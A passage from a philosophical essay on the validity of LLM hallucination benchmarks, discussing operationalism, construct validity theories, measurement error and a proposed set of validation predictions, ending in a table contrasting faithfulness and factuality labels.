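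Even if we could find out about hallucination only through benchmark rules, it wouldn't follow that "hallucination" means whatever those rules pick out. Astronomers learn the surface temperature of a distant star from its light, but a claim about the star's temperature isn't a claim about its light. The inference needs a further premise, that a word means no more than the procedure for applying it. That premise is operationalism, so the argument assumes what it was supposed to show.

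Bridgman later admitted that equating concepts with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Hasok Chang, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, notes that even if the whole world defined length by the standard metre in Paris, this would come nowhere near exhausting what we mean by length. The same goes for hallucination. People expect a hallucinated date to conflict with the records and to mislead anyone who relies on it, and these expectations are part of how they use the word. They also give us something to check a label against. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that without any such surplus meaning, asking whether a measuring method is valid would be pointless, because every method would be valid automatically. (The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl built their account of construct validity for concepts that do mean more than a test.)

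### What happens when someone corrects a label?

People who build benchmarks routinely treat some labels as mistaken. OpenAI's researchers counted some items in their own benchmark, SimpleQA, as faulty, and a later team rewrote reference answers that it considered wrong. If the labelling rule defined "hallucination", every label it produced would be right by definition, and it's hard to see what "faulty" could mean.

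The operationalist replies that a correction always compares one procedure with another, never a label with hallucination itself. Asking a third person the question or finding a better website is just another procedure with its own result. On this view, "the label was wrong" means "the quick procedure disagreed with the one we trust more".

This describes fairly accurately what people do, and laboratories check thermometers against other thermometers in the same way. But it doesn't explain why we trust one procedure more than another. When the overlap program rejects "The first public library in Velmora opened in 1911" and a careful reader accepts it, we assume the program is wrong. The operationalist might answer that careful reading is the standard by convention, but that gives up the original conclusion. "Hallucinated" in the overlap benchmark would then mean what the reader identifies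 as hallucinated, and the program would only estimate it.

We also correct the standard. If the careful reader relied on a website with a misprint, and the town archive shows that the library opened in 1912, we overrule the reader. If we then learn that a clerk misdated the archive's record, we overrule the archive too. Whatever procedure the operationalist names as final, we can describe evidence that would lead sensible people to reject its result. One could define the correct label as the verdict people would reach after unlimited checking, but nobody can carry out that operation, and the definition is hard to distinguish from simply saying when the library opened.

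Realists think that measurement estimates something independent of the method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, they argue that without real values it would be hard to explain what scientists mean by "error" and why they work to reduce it. They add that different procedures often agree because they respond to the same facts. But procedures can also agree because they share a bias, which weakens this evidence. For example, two judge models that learned from the same websites could both accept the misprint.

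The operationalist's reply is stronger when no fact settles which label is correct. In the UN Volunteers example, the revised reference allows an error of about 1%. The model's answer wasn't the recorded number, but whether to count an answer that is off by 0.6% as wrong is a choice, and a tolerance of 0.5% wouldn't have been a factual mistake. So this correction replaced one rule with another, as the operationalist says, whereas a change to the recorded number would have corrected a factual error. Many disputed labels involve both questions of fact and choices of rule.

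### Four objections from psychology

Psychologists took up operationalism more enthusiastically than physicists did. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, treated hunger as the time since the last feeding, and Edwin Boring declared that intelligence is what the tests test. Most philosophers had turned against the view by the middle of the twentieth century. The philosopher Elina Vessonen has defended a moderate version against four common objections. On her version, scientists can, and sometimes should, define a concept by a test.

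One objection to defining a concept by its measuring procedure comes from Carl Hempel, who thought that a separate concept for every procedure would be unmanageable and would defeat the aim of a simple, unified account of nature. It would also make results hard to compare. If one test of well-being correlates with income and another doesn't, it's unclear whether well-being is connected with income. Vessonen replies that scientists will discard concepts that prove useless and can link the rest. For example, researchers took two depression scales that conceive of depression somewhat differently and used regression to find the score on one that corresponds to the usual cut-off for remission on the other. Someone could try this with hallucination benchmarks, but the conversion would have to hold for new models as well as those used to fit it. The evidence so far isn't encouraging, since replacing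 overlap labels with a judge's labels lowered some detectors' scores and raised others.

Critics also accuse operationalists of antirealism, the denial that anything exists behind the test or that we could know about it. Vessonen's operationalist is only being cautious. She imagines an intelligence researcher in the early twentieth century whose test mixes memory tasks, vocabulary and puzzles. The researcher doesn't know whether the results depend on one ability, several abilities, or practice at taking tests. Defining intelligence *for now* as what the test measures lets her publish results without guessing. This defence works well for intelligence but less well for short factual questions, where we know the label is supposed to detect wrong answers and can check for them in other ways. Caution makes more sense when a label concerns something hidden, such as whether a model lacked the knowledge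 or merely failed to retrieve it.

A third worry is that the definition is arbitrary. If nothing outside the test constrains it, researchers can revise the test until it gives the results they want. In response, Vessonen borrows from Rudolf Carnap, who thought that scientists should judge a new concept by its exactness, simplicity, similarity to earlier usage and, above all, fruitfulness, meaning whether it supports generalisations. Whether a concept is fruitful depends partly on the world, and colleagues can reject one that isn't. But these criteria can still leave researchers a lot of freedom. The three formulas applied earlier to the same SimpleQA labels give very different gaps between the same two models, and all three are exact, simple and reasonably close to ordinary usage.

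The most important objection for benchmarks is that operationalism conflicts with the usual idea of measurement. We normally think that one thermometer can be more accurate than another, but if each defines its own temperature, neither can be inaccurate. Vessonen largely concedes this. An operationalist can assess precision, which is how consistent the results are when we repeat a measurement, but strictly speaking can't assess accuracy. To do that, the researcher has to propose a concept that goes beyond the test. For example, she might suppose that a questionnaire tracks people's overall judgment of their lives, and ask them to think aloud as they fill it in to see whether they make such a judgment. This concession is a serious problem for hallucination benchmarks, because a program that flags every answer longer than eight words is perfectly precise even though it doesn't check for hallucinations.

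Vessonen's "respectful operationalism" partly makes up for this. According to the blog post *Respectful Operationalism, Realism, and Models of Measurement Error in Psychometrics*, respectful operationalists define the measured attribute by the test but also validate the test for meanings and uses beyond it. A benchmark designer could define "hallucinated" as "flagged by this judge under these instructions" and then show that people who rely on flagged answers are usually misled. A realist would ask for the same evidence. The two would disagree only if the results were bad, and someone choosing a model could safely ignore that disagreement. The realist would say that the labels were wrong, while the respectful operationalist would say that they were right but that the concept wasn't worth having.

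### Labels as data

So far the argument has mostly been about single labels, but people quote the score, and they usually want it as evidence of a lasting tendency of the model. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, distinguish data from phenomena. Data are the particular records that an investigation produces, such as thermometer readings. Phenomena are the stable features of the world that data are evidence for, such as the melting point of lead.

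One standard way to measure the melting point of lead is to put powdered lead in a very thin tube, attach a temperature sensor, and take a reading when the tube changes colour. Repeated readings differ slightly, because the sensor isn't quite at the temperature of the lead and the observer can't tell exactly when melting begins. If the errors are independent, similar in size, additive, and as likely to be too high as too low, the readings will form a bell curve around the true value, and their mean will be a good estimate of it. The experimenter might then report 327.5 ± 0.1 °C, even if no single reading was 327.5. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about that temperature, but not why the fourth reading was a little high, which depends on the purity of the sample, the thermometer, and the observer.

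On this view, hallucination labels are data. A label depends on the model's answer, but also on the reference answer, the judge, the instructions and the threshold. The phenomenon might be a model's tendency to give false dates when it hasn't learned the correct ones. A theory of language models should explain that tendency, but we shouldn't expect it to explain why a particular answer got its label, which may have more to do with the judge.

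Averaging removes random errors, but it can't remove errors that lean one way. Let $\pi$ be the share of a model's answers that are really false, $s$ the share of false answers that the rule flags, and $f$ the share of true answers that it flags by mistake. The expected score is

$$r = s\pi + f(1-\pi).$$

If 20% of the answers are false, and the rule flags 90% of those ($s$) and 10% of the rest ($f$), the score ($r$) will be about 26%. Increasing the number of questions from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the standard error from about 1.4 percentage points to about 0.14, but the estimate is still centred on 26% rather than 20%. If $s$ and $f$ are known, the true rate can be calculated as $\pi = (r-f)/(s-f)$. A strict operationalist would not apply this correction, because if the rule defines hallucination, then $s$ is 1 and $f$ is 0 whatever the rule flags.

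The distinction between data and phenomena doesn't refute operationalism by itself, because it assumes that there is a phenomenon to find. Woodward (2011), in *Data and phenomena*, restated the distinction and defended it against several criticisms, but no general defence can show that a particular set of labels reflects one stable phenomenon. There is good evidence that measurements of lead do, but the evidence from the previous section suggests that hallucination labels reflect several phenomena, so a single score may average over largely unrelated tendencies.

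### The circle of measure and concept

To choose a good labelling rule, we need to know what hallucination is. But we learn what it is by studying examples, and we need a rule to pick them out. Physicists faced the same circularity when they began measuring temperature. Ernst Mach pointed out that different thermometer fluids expand at different rates as they warm up, and that these rates aren't proportional to one another. Scientists needed a reliable thermometer to find out which fluid expands evenly with temperature, but they needed such a fluid to make the thermometer. Mach thought the question of which fluid expands evenly had no answer until scientists chose a standard.

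Chang thinks that scientists can work through the circle without an arbitrary choice, by a process he calls "epistemic iteration". They begin with a crude practice that they have some reason to trust, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. With temperature, they started by ordering things roughly and ambiguously from hot to cold. Instruments that agreed with most of this ordering gave steadier results, which people could then use to correct the original judgments. More stable instruments allowed sharper tests of theories, and better theories led to better instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view in the work of Bas van Fraassen, for whom the circle looks vicious only if we insist on a starting point that presupposes nothing.

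In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which was far beyond the range of mercury thermometers. He noticed that clay shrinks when it gets very hot, assumed that it shrinks in proportion to the temperature, and set the zero of his scale at red heat. He now had a new operation and a new scale, which would have satisfied Bridgman. But people wanted his readings in ordinary degrees, so he linked his scale to Fahrenheit's through the expansion of silver and got 21,877 °F for his air-furnace.

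The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that this sort of figure couldn't be right. Every practical chemist knew that silver melts soon after it reaches a bright red heat, and melting it didn't take enough fuel or draught for its melting point to be 4½ times higher than red heat. Daniell's argument relied on people knowing that more fuel gives more heat, and that a crucible on a steady fire keeps getting hotter up to a point. The second premise of the operationalist's argument therefore fails even when people have no agreed instrument, because a concept has uses besides measurement, and these can show that a measure is wrong.

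Hallucination has uses of this kind too. A lawyer who cites an invented case in court finds out that something is wrong without a benchmark. Anyone can see that the answers "1911" and "It opened in 1911" give the same date, so a rule that passes one and fails the other is not measuring errors about dates. The moves from word overlap to judge models, and from SimpleQA to its cleaned-up successor, look like the beginning of an iteration in Chang's sense.

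Iteration only helps if successive measures are checked against something besides each other. If designers accept each new judge because it agrees with the last one, the measures will become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Iteration on temperature produced one refined concept, but successful iteration on hallucination could well end with several concepts and no further use for the general term.

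### When it pays to confuse the two

Mussgnug argues that confusing a concept with its measure can be useful to researchers, and calls this "AI operationalism". His main case is a 2015 article by Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues, who used mobile-phone records to predict poverty in Rwanda. They surveyed about 900 phone users, asking a few questions about what they owned, and combined the answers into an index. They then trained a model to predict the index from phone records. Averaged by district, the predictions correlated at 0.916 with a wealth index from an established household survey.

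The article describes this as predicting "poverty" and doesn't discuss the limits of the index. The index reflects possessions such as a car, a television or a certain type of house, which change slowly. That makes it a poor choice for providing frequent updates between surveys, one of the main advantages claimed for such models. Mussgnug attributes the index's popularity to convenience, since the survey data are openly available and assets are easier than income or consumption to predict from phone records and satellite images.

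This leaves a gap between what the models predict and what policymakers need, and calling both "poverty" hides it. A government wants to reduce poverty, so a model that predicts "poverty" seems relevant. Using the word this way also protects the measure from criticism, because if "poverty" just means the index, anyone who objects that the index misses something important is talking about a different concept. Boring's remark about intelligence had the same effect, and Mussgnug notes that it came up in connection with a mental-testing programme in the US armed forces, where the new science benefited from looking useful.

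He doesn't claim that researchers plan this. He observes that the confusion seems more common when researchers predict a convenient index than when they predict an established measure of poverty, and that they could avoid it without any philosophical skill by writing that they predict the wealth index. Neither observation is conclusive. The first compares examples and isn't a systematic count, and "poverty" is a shorter and more familiar term than "wealth index". Still, it seems plausible that a habit lasts longer when it benefits the people who have it.

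His evidence doesn't cover hallucination, but the incentives look similar. "Our method reduces hallucination" attracts more readers than "our method reduces the share of answers that score below 0.3 on ROUGE-L". If a critic points out that many of the low-scoring answers are true, the researchers can cite the definition in their methods section, while other readers still understand "hallucination" in the title in its ordinary sense.

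### Can a benchmark change the meaning of the word?

Even if no benchmark's rule defines hallucination today, a popular benchmark's rule might eventually do so, because words mean what people use them to mean and a benchmark can change how people use them. Researchers report results on the benchmark because others did. Reviewers come to expect those results, developers tune their models to the benchmark, and designers check new benchmarks against it. Students learn the word "hallucination" from its examples. In time, someone who uses the word differently may seem to be making a mistake.

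In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) think something like this has happened with toxicity, meaning hateful or abusive language. The benchmark RealToxicityPrompts uses a tool called Perspective API to score a model's outputs automatically. Branford and Kraft describe it as the accepted standard for classifying toxicity, used in larger evaluation suites despite its known biases and limitations. They argue that such standards influence which models people develop and deploy.

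But Perspective API is due to shut down, and people will presumably look for another tool that does the same job, ideally with fewer biases. If toxicity had come to mean "what Perspective API scores highly", any replacement would measure something else. This suggests that people can treat even a dominant standard as a way of detecting something rather than a definition of it.

Researchers still use too many different rules for labelling hallucinations for there to be a convention strong enough to test. If they settled on a single rule, and "hallucination" came to mean "flagged by that rule", the word's meaning would have legitimately changed. But what people had learned about hallucination in the old sense wouldn't carry over. For example, "Hallucinations endanger patients" would become a new claim about flagged answers, and someone would have to find out whether it was true.

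### When is stipulation legitimate?

Scientists often stipulate what a term means. Since 2019, the kilogram has been defined by fixing the numerical value of the Planck constant, which is therefore correct by definition. Stipulation is also harmless in a theorem about hallucination as the theorem defines it, or in an artificial world whose designer decides all the facts. It causes problems when the word already has a meaning that people rely on.

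First, the definition should be explicit and complete, and should appear where readers will see it. A 2017 paper by Pokhriyal and Jacques, one of the few in the poverty literature to do this, states that "poverty" refers throughout to a particular international index. A benchmark's definition would include the questions, the reference answers, the instructions, the version of the judge and any threshold. Vessonen recommends attaching the measure to the claim itself, as in "well-being, construed as the satisfaction of preferences expressed in questionnaire Q". This wording is clumsy, but it prevents most misunderstandings.

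The conclusions also have to stay within the definition unless separate evidence supports going further. A developer who reports fewer flagged answers can't conclude that doctors can now rely on the model more without evidence about doctors' questions and about whether the flagged answers were the harmful ones.

Defining a phenomenon by how it is measured is easier to defend if the definition is provisional. The historian and philosopher of science Uljana Feest argues that the early operationalists in psychology mostly used definitions this way, to specify temporarily which observations would count as signs of what they wanted to study. Mussgnug sees the same role for limited and explicit operational definitions in new areas of machine learning, though less so for established concepts such as poverty. Hallucination is partly an established concept and partly a new one. People knew what a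 false date was long before language models, so a benchmark shouldn't redefine it. What happens inside a model when it produces a false date is a newer question, and a rough definition may be the only way to start studying it.

Finally, anyone who stipulates a definition should state its purpose, so that others can argue that a different definition would serve it better. For example, an engineer making a quick comparison of two versions of a model can define "hallucinated" as "flagged by the judge", because the purpose is to decide which version to examine more closely. A colleague can then object that the judge is too strict about long answers. The stipulation is no longer legitimate if the engineer replies that the flagged long answers are hallucinations by definition.

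## What would make a hallucination metric valid?

Anyone who treats a score as evidence of something beyond its own labelling rule has to justify doing so. Psychologists faced this problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence, and most later work on it starts from Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They write that a test needs construct validation whenever someone interprets it as a measure of an attribute that is not "operationally defined".

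An operationalist who defines "hallucinated" as "flagged by this judge" therefore doesn't have to validate the label, but needs evidence before treating the flags as a sign of anything else, such as false dates. Cronbach and Meehl's example is hunger, which Tolman had equated with the time since the last feeding. A psychologist interested in an animal's need for food won't accept this definition, because it leaves out how much energy the animal has used.

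A hallucination metric could be checked against a trusted standard, such as expert annotators, but the standard may be no better than the metric. Cronbach and Meehl imagine researchers who suspect that patients who count the dots in a figure are compulsively rigid, and who check this against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots seems about as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so it would be arbitrary to treat the psychiatrist's ratings as the standard.

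They recommend collecting several kinds of evidence instead. Suppose students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of the students' tenseness and at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt their thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

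This approach requires researchers to set out the web of relations they expect, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network. Some of those relations must involve something observable, and repeated failures to observe the expected relations count against the claim that the test measures the construct. The people who use a test also have to share the network. If Ann uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks and Ben includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces Ben that a test measures aggressiveness can convince Ann that it doesn't. Researchers who define hallucination by falsity and those who define it by lack of support can disagree about a metric in much the same way.

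### Three accounts of validity

For Cronbach and Meehl, the network both supplies evidence and gives the construct its meaning, so we will know exactly what anxiety is only when we know all the laws that involve it. On this *nomological account*, a test is valid to the degree that its observed relations match the expected ones.

Borsboom (2003), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, objects that psychology's networks are far too thin to establish what a test measures. If we expect intelligence to go with more general knowledge and less crime, an IQ test that shows both correlations still might not measure intelligence, because many other attributes could show the same pattern. A richer network would rule out some of these alternatives, but Borsboom thinks that even a perfect correlation with an attribute wouldn't show that a test measures it. For example, the loudness of thunder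 and the intensity of lightning rise and fall together because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge, but a sound meter doesn't measure lightning.

Cronbach and Meehl knew that psychology's nomological networks were vague, but argued that even a vague network gives constructs whatever meaning they have. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* calls the view of theories as nomological networks outmoded and proposes judging theories by how well they explain the evidence. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists have used these networks to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

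Samuel Messick and Michael Kane moved validity from the test to the conclusions that people draw from it. As Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, puts it, what needs to be valid is the meaning of the score and any action based on it. On this *inferential account*, the same score can support one use and not another. A judge's flags may be good enough for choosing which version of a model to inspect, but not for promising a hospital fewer false dosages. (Kane breaks the argument from score to conclusion into a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own support.)

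Messick also considers the consequences of using a test when judging its validity, but harm counts against validity only if it comes from a flaw in the test. This would be the case if a hospital rejected a good model because the labelling rule marks long but true answers as wrong. If accurate scores led the hospital to drop a model that its staff liked, he would call this a policy problem.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to using "validity" for two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should act on it. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends combining them because evidence supports an interpretation *for* a proposed use. The main American professional standards for testing also combine them. This seems reasonable for hallucination scores, since people mostly want them to help make a decision.

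A bigger difficulty is that the inferential account doesn't define the construct. Researchers have to decide what hallucination is before they can build a careful argument from labels to "this model hallucinates less", and they disagree about what it is.

Borsboom wants validity to be a property of the test itself again. He imagines a test that only asks people to write down a number between 70 and 130. The interpretation "these scores measure no psychological attribute" has excellent support, yet the test is worthless, so he concludes that a valid interpretation is not the same as a valid test. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) instead offers a causal account, in which a test validly measures an attribute when that attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. For example, a sound meter measures thunder rather than lightning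 because only the thunder moves its needle.

By Borsboom's standard, some familiar scores don't measure anything. A socioeconomic status score computed from salary, education and neighbourhood is an index rather than a measurement, because the status doesn't cause the salary. An overall hallucination score that added up false dates, unsupported additions and invented sources would probably be an index too, though it might still be useful.

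The main objection to the causal account is that someone has to show that the attribute exists, and Borsboom accepts that such claims are hard to prove or refute. If we grant that it exists, though, the conditions are surprisingly easy to meet. When the reference answer is "1911", a word-overlap program scores "1911" as 1 and "1912" as 0. The correctness of the date affects the score, so the program seems to count as valid, even though it fails true answers written in full sentences. Borsboom treats *how well* a test measures as a separate, technical matter, but that is most of what someone choosing a benchmark needs to know.

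### Which account suits language models?

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that the nomological account is the best of the three for research on what language models can do. His main example is reasoning. The causal account requires reasoning to exist inside a model, and he thinks it is unclear what this would mean. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings, have mainly found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as recalling where Paris is or adding numbers.

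Defenders of the causal account could reply that nobody should talk about measuring reasoning in models until someone finds it there. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do. Defenders could instead identify reasoning with the behaviour itself, but one kind of behaviour generally doesn't cause another, so the account would lose its causal part and end up close to the nomological one.

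He rejects the inferential account because it offers little help with working out what a construct is. He answers Borsboom's complaint about thin networks by pointing out that psychologists struggle to get the same people to take dozens of tests, whereas anyone can run another benchmark on the same models.

Freiesleben's procedure starts with the network before turning to benchmarks. For reasoning, he borrows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported model of how human mental abilities are related. Researchers then design and check tests of narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and combine the results into a reasoning score. Next, they check whether this score relates to other scores as the theory predicts. It should correlate with working memory, for example, but not with emotional intelligence. If the results conflict with the theory, he would usually suspect the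 benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature.

This procedure suits hallucination less well than reasoning, because hallucination has no comparably established theory of human ability to borrow from. Researchers would have to build the network of expected relations mostly from what they know about training. Borrowing from human psychology can also go wrong. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority orders participants to give someone electric shocks. Models told to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models with no assigned personality. The paper presents this as a reversal of the expected relation, and reports that in other cases the expected relations appeared or vanished depending on the task.

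Running cheap benchmarks on many models doesn't fully answer Borsboom's objection either. Larger or newer models tend to do better at nearly everything, so a hallucination score will probably correlate with scores for mathematics, coding and translation, whatever it measures. Many models also share training data and methods, so fifty models provide much less independent evidence than fifty people. Experiments that change one thing about a question or an answer, while keeping the model the same, should be more informative than correlations across models.

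The causal account, however, looks stronger for hallucination than for reasoning. If the town archive shows that the Velmora library opened in 1911 and the model answers 1912, we can say the answer is false without a theory of machine minds. If the reference answer is sound and the judge is careful, that falsity makes a difference to the label.

A model's *tendency* to give false answers is harder to identify, but it may be possible. Suppose researchers found an internal state that occurs when a model has no stored date and invents one, and suppressing that state made the model decline the question instead. The state would be a good candidate for an attribute that exists and causes false assertions, and researchers could check whether a benchmark's labels correspond to it. The narrow mechanisms that Freiesleben mentions, such as those for the location of Paris, involve recalling single facts,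 which is much closer to this case than to reasoning in general.

An internal signal that only predicts false answers wouldn't be enough, since lightning predicts thunder without measuring it. If several different states led to false answers, Borsboom's account would require a separate test for each, which would fit the evidence that "hallucination" covers several kinds of error.

So Freiesleben's conclusion seems right for hallucination in the broad sense, where nobody can identify a single attribute, but less convincing for false statements about particular facts. For those statements, the causal account gives a clearer idea of what would make a label valid, and the network can be used to test whether a label is valid. Freiesleben allows for this, noting that causal structures, if they exist, should produce systematic correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition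 for validity.

### A small network for hallucination

Suppose we want to measure a model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact when people ask it about particular facts. A first network could contain five predictions:

| What we should see | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| The rate rises as facts get rarer in the training text | The labels reflect something other than missing knowledge, or rarity matters less than we thought |
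| The rate falls when the prompt includes a correct source | The rule misjudges answers that match the source, or the model doesn't use the source |
| A label stays the same when a tester adds true detail to the answer | The rule responds to length or wording |
| A label changes when a tester replaces a correct date with a false one | The rule misses falsehoods |
| Telling the model to decline when unsure lowers the rate but costs few correct answers | The rule counts admitted ignorance as hallucination, or the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy |

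The prediction about rarity extends the reasoning of Kalai and colleagues about birthdays that appear only once in the training text. If the rate stayed flat, the labels might be at fault, but Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was poor. Researchers outside a company usually can't search a model's training text, so they might estimate rarity from the number of web pages that mention a fact, and a bad estimate could hide a real effect.

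If supplying a correct source doesn't lower the hallucination rate, reading a sample of the answers still labelled "hallucinated" often helps to choose between these explanations. If the answers agree with the source, the labelling rule is at fault. If they contradict it, the labels are correct and our theory of how models use sources needs to change.

The two predictions about edited answers test the rule most directly, because a person makes the edits and no theory about models is involved. If "It opened in 1911" passes but "It opened in 1911, on the north side of the square" fails, although both are true, the rule isn't measuring false assertion. Someone who defines hallucination as lack of support might accept this result if the source doesn't mention the square, so the prediction also shows which construct a benchmark is closer to. The edit that introduces a false date is also necessary,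 because a rule that never flagged anything would pass the test that adds true detail.

The last prediction responds to Borsboom's objection. Ignorance should also increase with rarity and decrease when a source is available, so the results for rarity and sources can't distinguish a measure of hallucination from a measure of ignorance. A model that knows little but admits when it doesn't know an answer should do badly on a test of knowledge and well on a test of hallucination.

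When a prediction fails, researchers may change either the rule or the theory. Cronbach and Meehl insist on then testing the revised version on fresh data. Otherwise researchers could keep adjusting the network until it fitted whatever results the benchmark produced.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence a score needs depends on the claim it is used to support. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims about a criterion, which people can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which they can't. For example, "This model gets 20% of these Velmora questions wrong" is a claim about a criterion, while "This model tends to make up local history" is a claim about a construct and goes much further beyond the data. A benchmark may support the first claim even if it can't support the second.

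Messick describes two ways a test can miss its construct. One is *construct underrepresentation*, in which the test is too narrow to cover important parts of the construct. A benchmark that asks only for dates underrepresents hallucination in general, because it doesn't test whether a model invents court cases or adds unsupported diagnoses to summaries.

*Construct-irrelevant variance* is consistent variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. It can make a test too hard for some test-takers, as when a history exam uses such difficult language that weak readers fail questions whose answers they know. A word-overlap rule similarly penalizes models that answer in full sentences. It can also make a test too easy, as when a reading test uses a passage that some pupils already know well. A model that saw the benchmark's questions during training has the same advantage, and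 its low hallucination rate may not carry over to new questions.

People can reasonably disagree about what is irrelevant. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which a test of mathematical knowledge should probably exclude but a test of broader "mathematical power" should include. Similarly, how confidently a model states a wrong answer is irrelevant to a test of factual correctness, but highly relevant if hallucination means presenting falsehoods as fact.

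Researchers can look for these problems with several kinds of evidence:

- *Content* evidence concerns whether the questions represent the whole area that the claim covers. A designer could draw Velmora questions at random from a full list of recorded events, rather than keeping only the ones that models got wrong.
- *Criterion* evidence compares the results with a standard that people already trust. For example, two archivists could label 500 of the same answers as the judge model, and the designer could see how often they agree.
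- *Predictive* evidence is criterion evidence in which the standard comes later. If the score is any good, it should predict how many false dates the library's visitors receive from the model over the following month.
- *Convergent* evidence comes from tests that should agree. Two independently written benchmarks of false answers about local history should put models in roughly the same order.
- *Discriminant* evidence comes from tests that should not agree, or should agree less. A hallucination score shouldn't mostly reflect how well models follow formatting instructions.

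Convergent and discriminant evidence work best together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics benchmarks, whose scores should correlate with one another, and more strongly than with scores on tests of other abilities. If hallucination benchmarks correlated at 0.8 with each other and at 0.8 with coding benchmarks, they might all be measuring general ability.

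Correlations can sometimes put bounds on how much of a score reflects the construct, because the square of a correlation is the share of variance two measures have in common. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge and at 0.60 with performance on a creative laboratory problem. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least $0.40^2 = 16\%$ of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. At least $0.60^2 = 36\%$ appears relevant, but this is tentative because the test and the laboratory problem might share something other than creativity. The relevant share then lies between 36% and 84%.

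The same calculation would be risky for hallucination. It assumes that creativity is unrelated to knowledge, and we can't assume that hallucination is unrelated to a model's other abilities. Weaker models may both invent more facts and make more formatting mistakes. None of this evidence helps much if the construct is incoherent, as *From Prompts to Constructs* points out about correlations with outside measures.

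### How often do benchmarks provide this evidence?

The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues gives some idea of current practice. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out those that were clearly off topic, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read these, kept 445, and answered a fixed set of questions about how each benchmark defined its phenomenon, chose its tasks, scored answers and justified its claims.

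Nearly every article had a weakness, and missing or contested definitions were only part of the problem. Researchers picked questions purely because they were easy to obtain in 12.3% of cases, and partly for that reason in another 27.0%. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so many published differences could be noise.

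Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers counted cases in which researchers merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. About a third compared their results with similar benchmarks (35.2%), and similar shares compared them with human performance (32.4%) or a more realistic setting (31.2%). Most of these articles therefore lack convergent and predictive evidence.

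The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 47.8% figure for contested definitions is also uncertain, because the appendix lists 225 phenomena with contested definitions and 203 with widely agreed ones, which would put the contested share slightly above half. But small errors in the counts wouldn't change the overall pattern. The review also covers benchmarks of all kinds, not just those for hallucination, and leaves out tests that companies release without peer review.

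Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the phenomenon, measure nothing else, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test questions to leak into training text, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. They accept that some benchmarks won't meet every item on their checklist, but want designers to explain the ones they skip.

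Their advice on measuring nothing else is especially useful for hallucination. If a task depends on knowledge that the benchmark isn't meant to test, they suggest testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the scores. A designer could use Kim and colleagues' rephrasing test to estimate which Velmora facts the model knows, and report false answers separately for those facts and for the rest. The error analysis they recommend takes even less work, since it can begin with someone reading a few hundred flagged answers. If many are true, the designer should fix the rule before publishing a rate.

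## Do automatic labels track factual errors?

Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers from three language models for factual errors, then labelled the same answers with several common automatic methods. Some of these methods flagged most of the answers that the human annotator had accepted. The main reason seems to be that they test whether the reference answer supports everything the model wrote, and a true statement can easily fail that test.

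### Support and truth

Valjakka and colleagues write $a$ for an answer, $c$ for a claim in it, and $R$ for the reference answers stored for the question. $R \models c$ means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ means that it contradicts the claim. They then define two criteria, in which 1 stands for "hallucinated":

$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=1 \iff \exists\, c \in a:\ R \not\models c$$

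$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=1 \iff \exists\, c \in a:\ R \models \neg c \ \text{ or } \ (c \text{ is specific and false})$$

Under the first criterion, faithfulness, one unsupported claim makes the answer a hallucination. Under the second, factual correctness, an answer fails only if it contradicts the reference or gets a specific detail wrong, such as a name, date or place. Suppose the Velmora library opened in 1911 in a former grain store, and the reference is just "1911". An answer that gives both the date and the building fails the first criterion, because the reference doesn't include the building, but passes the second because both details are correct.

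| Answer | $y_{\text{faith}}$ | $y_{\text{fact}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1911. | 0 | 0 |
| It opened in 1911, in a former chapel. | 1 | 1 |
| It opened in 1912. | 1 | 1 |
| It opened in 1911, in a former grain store. | 1 | 0 |

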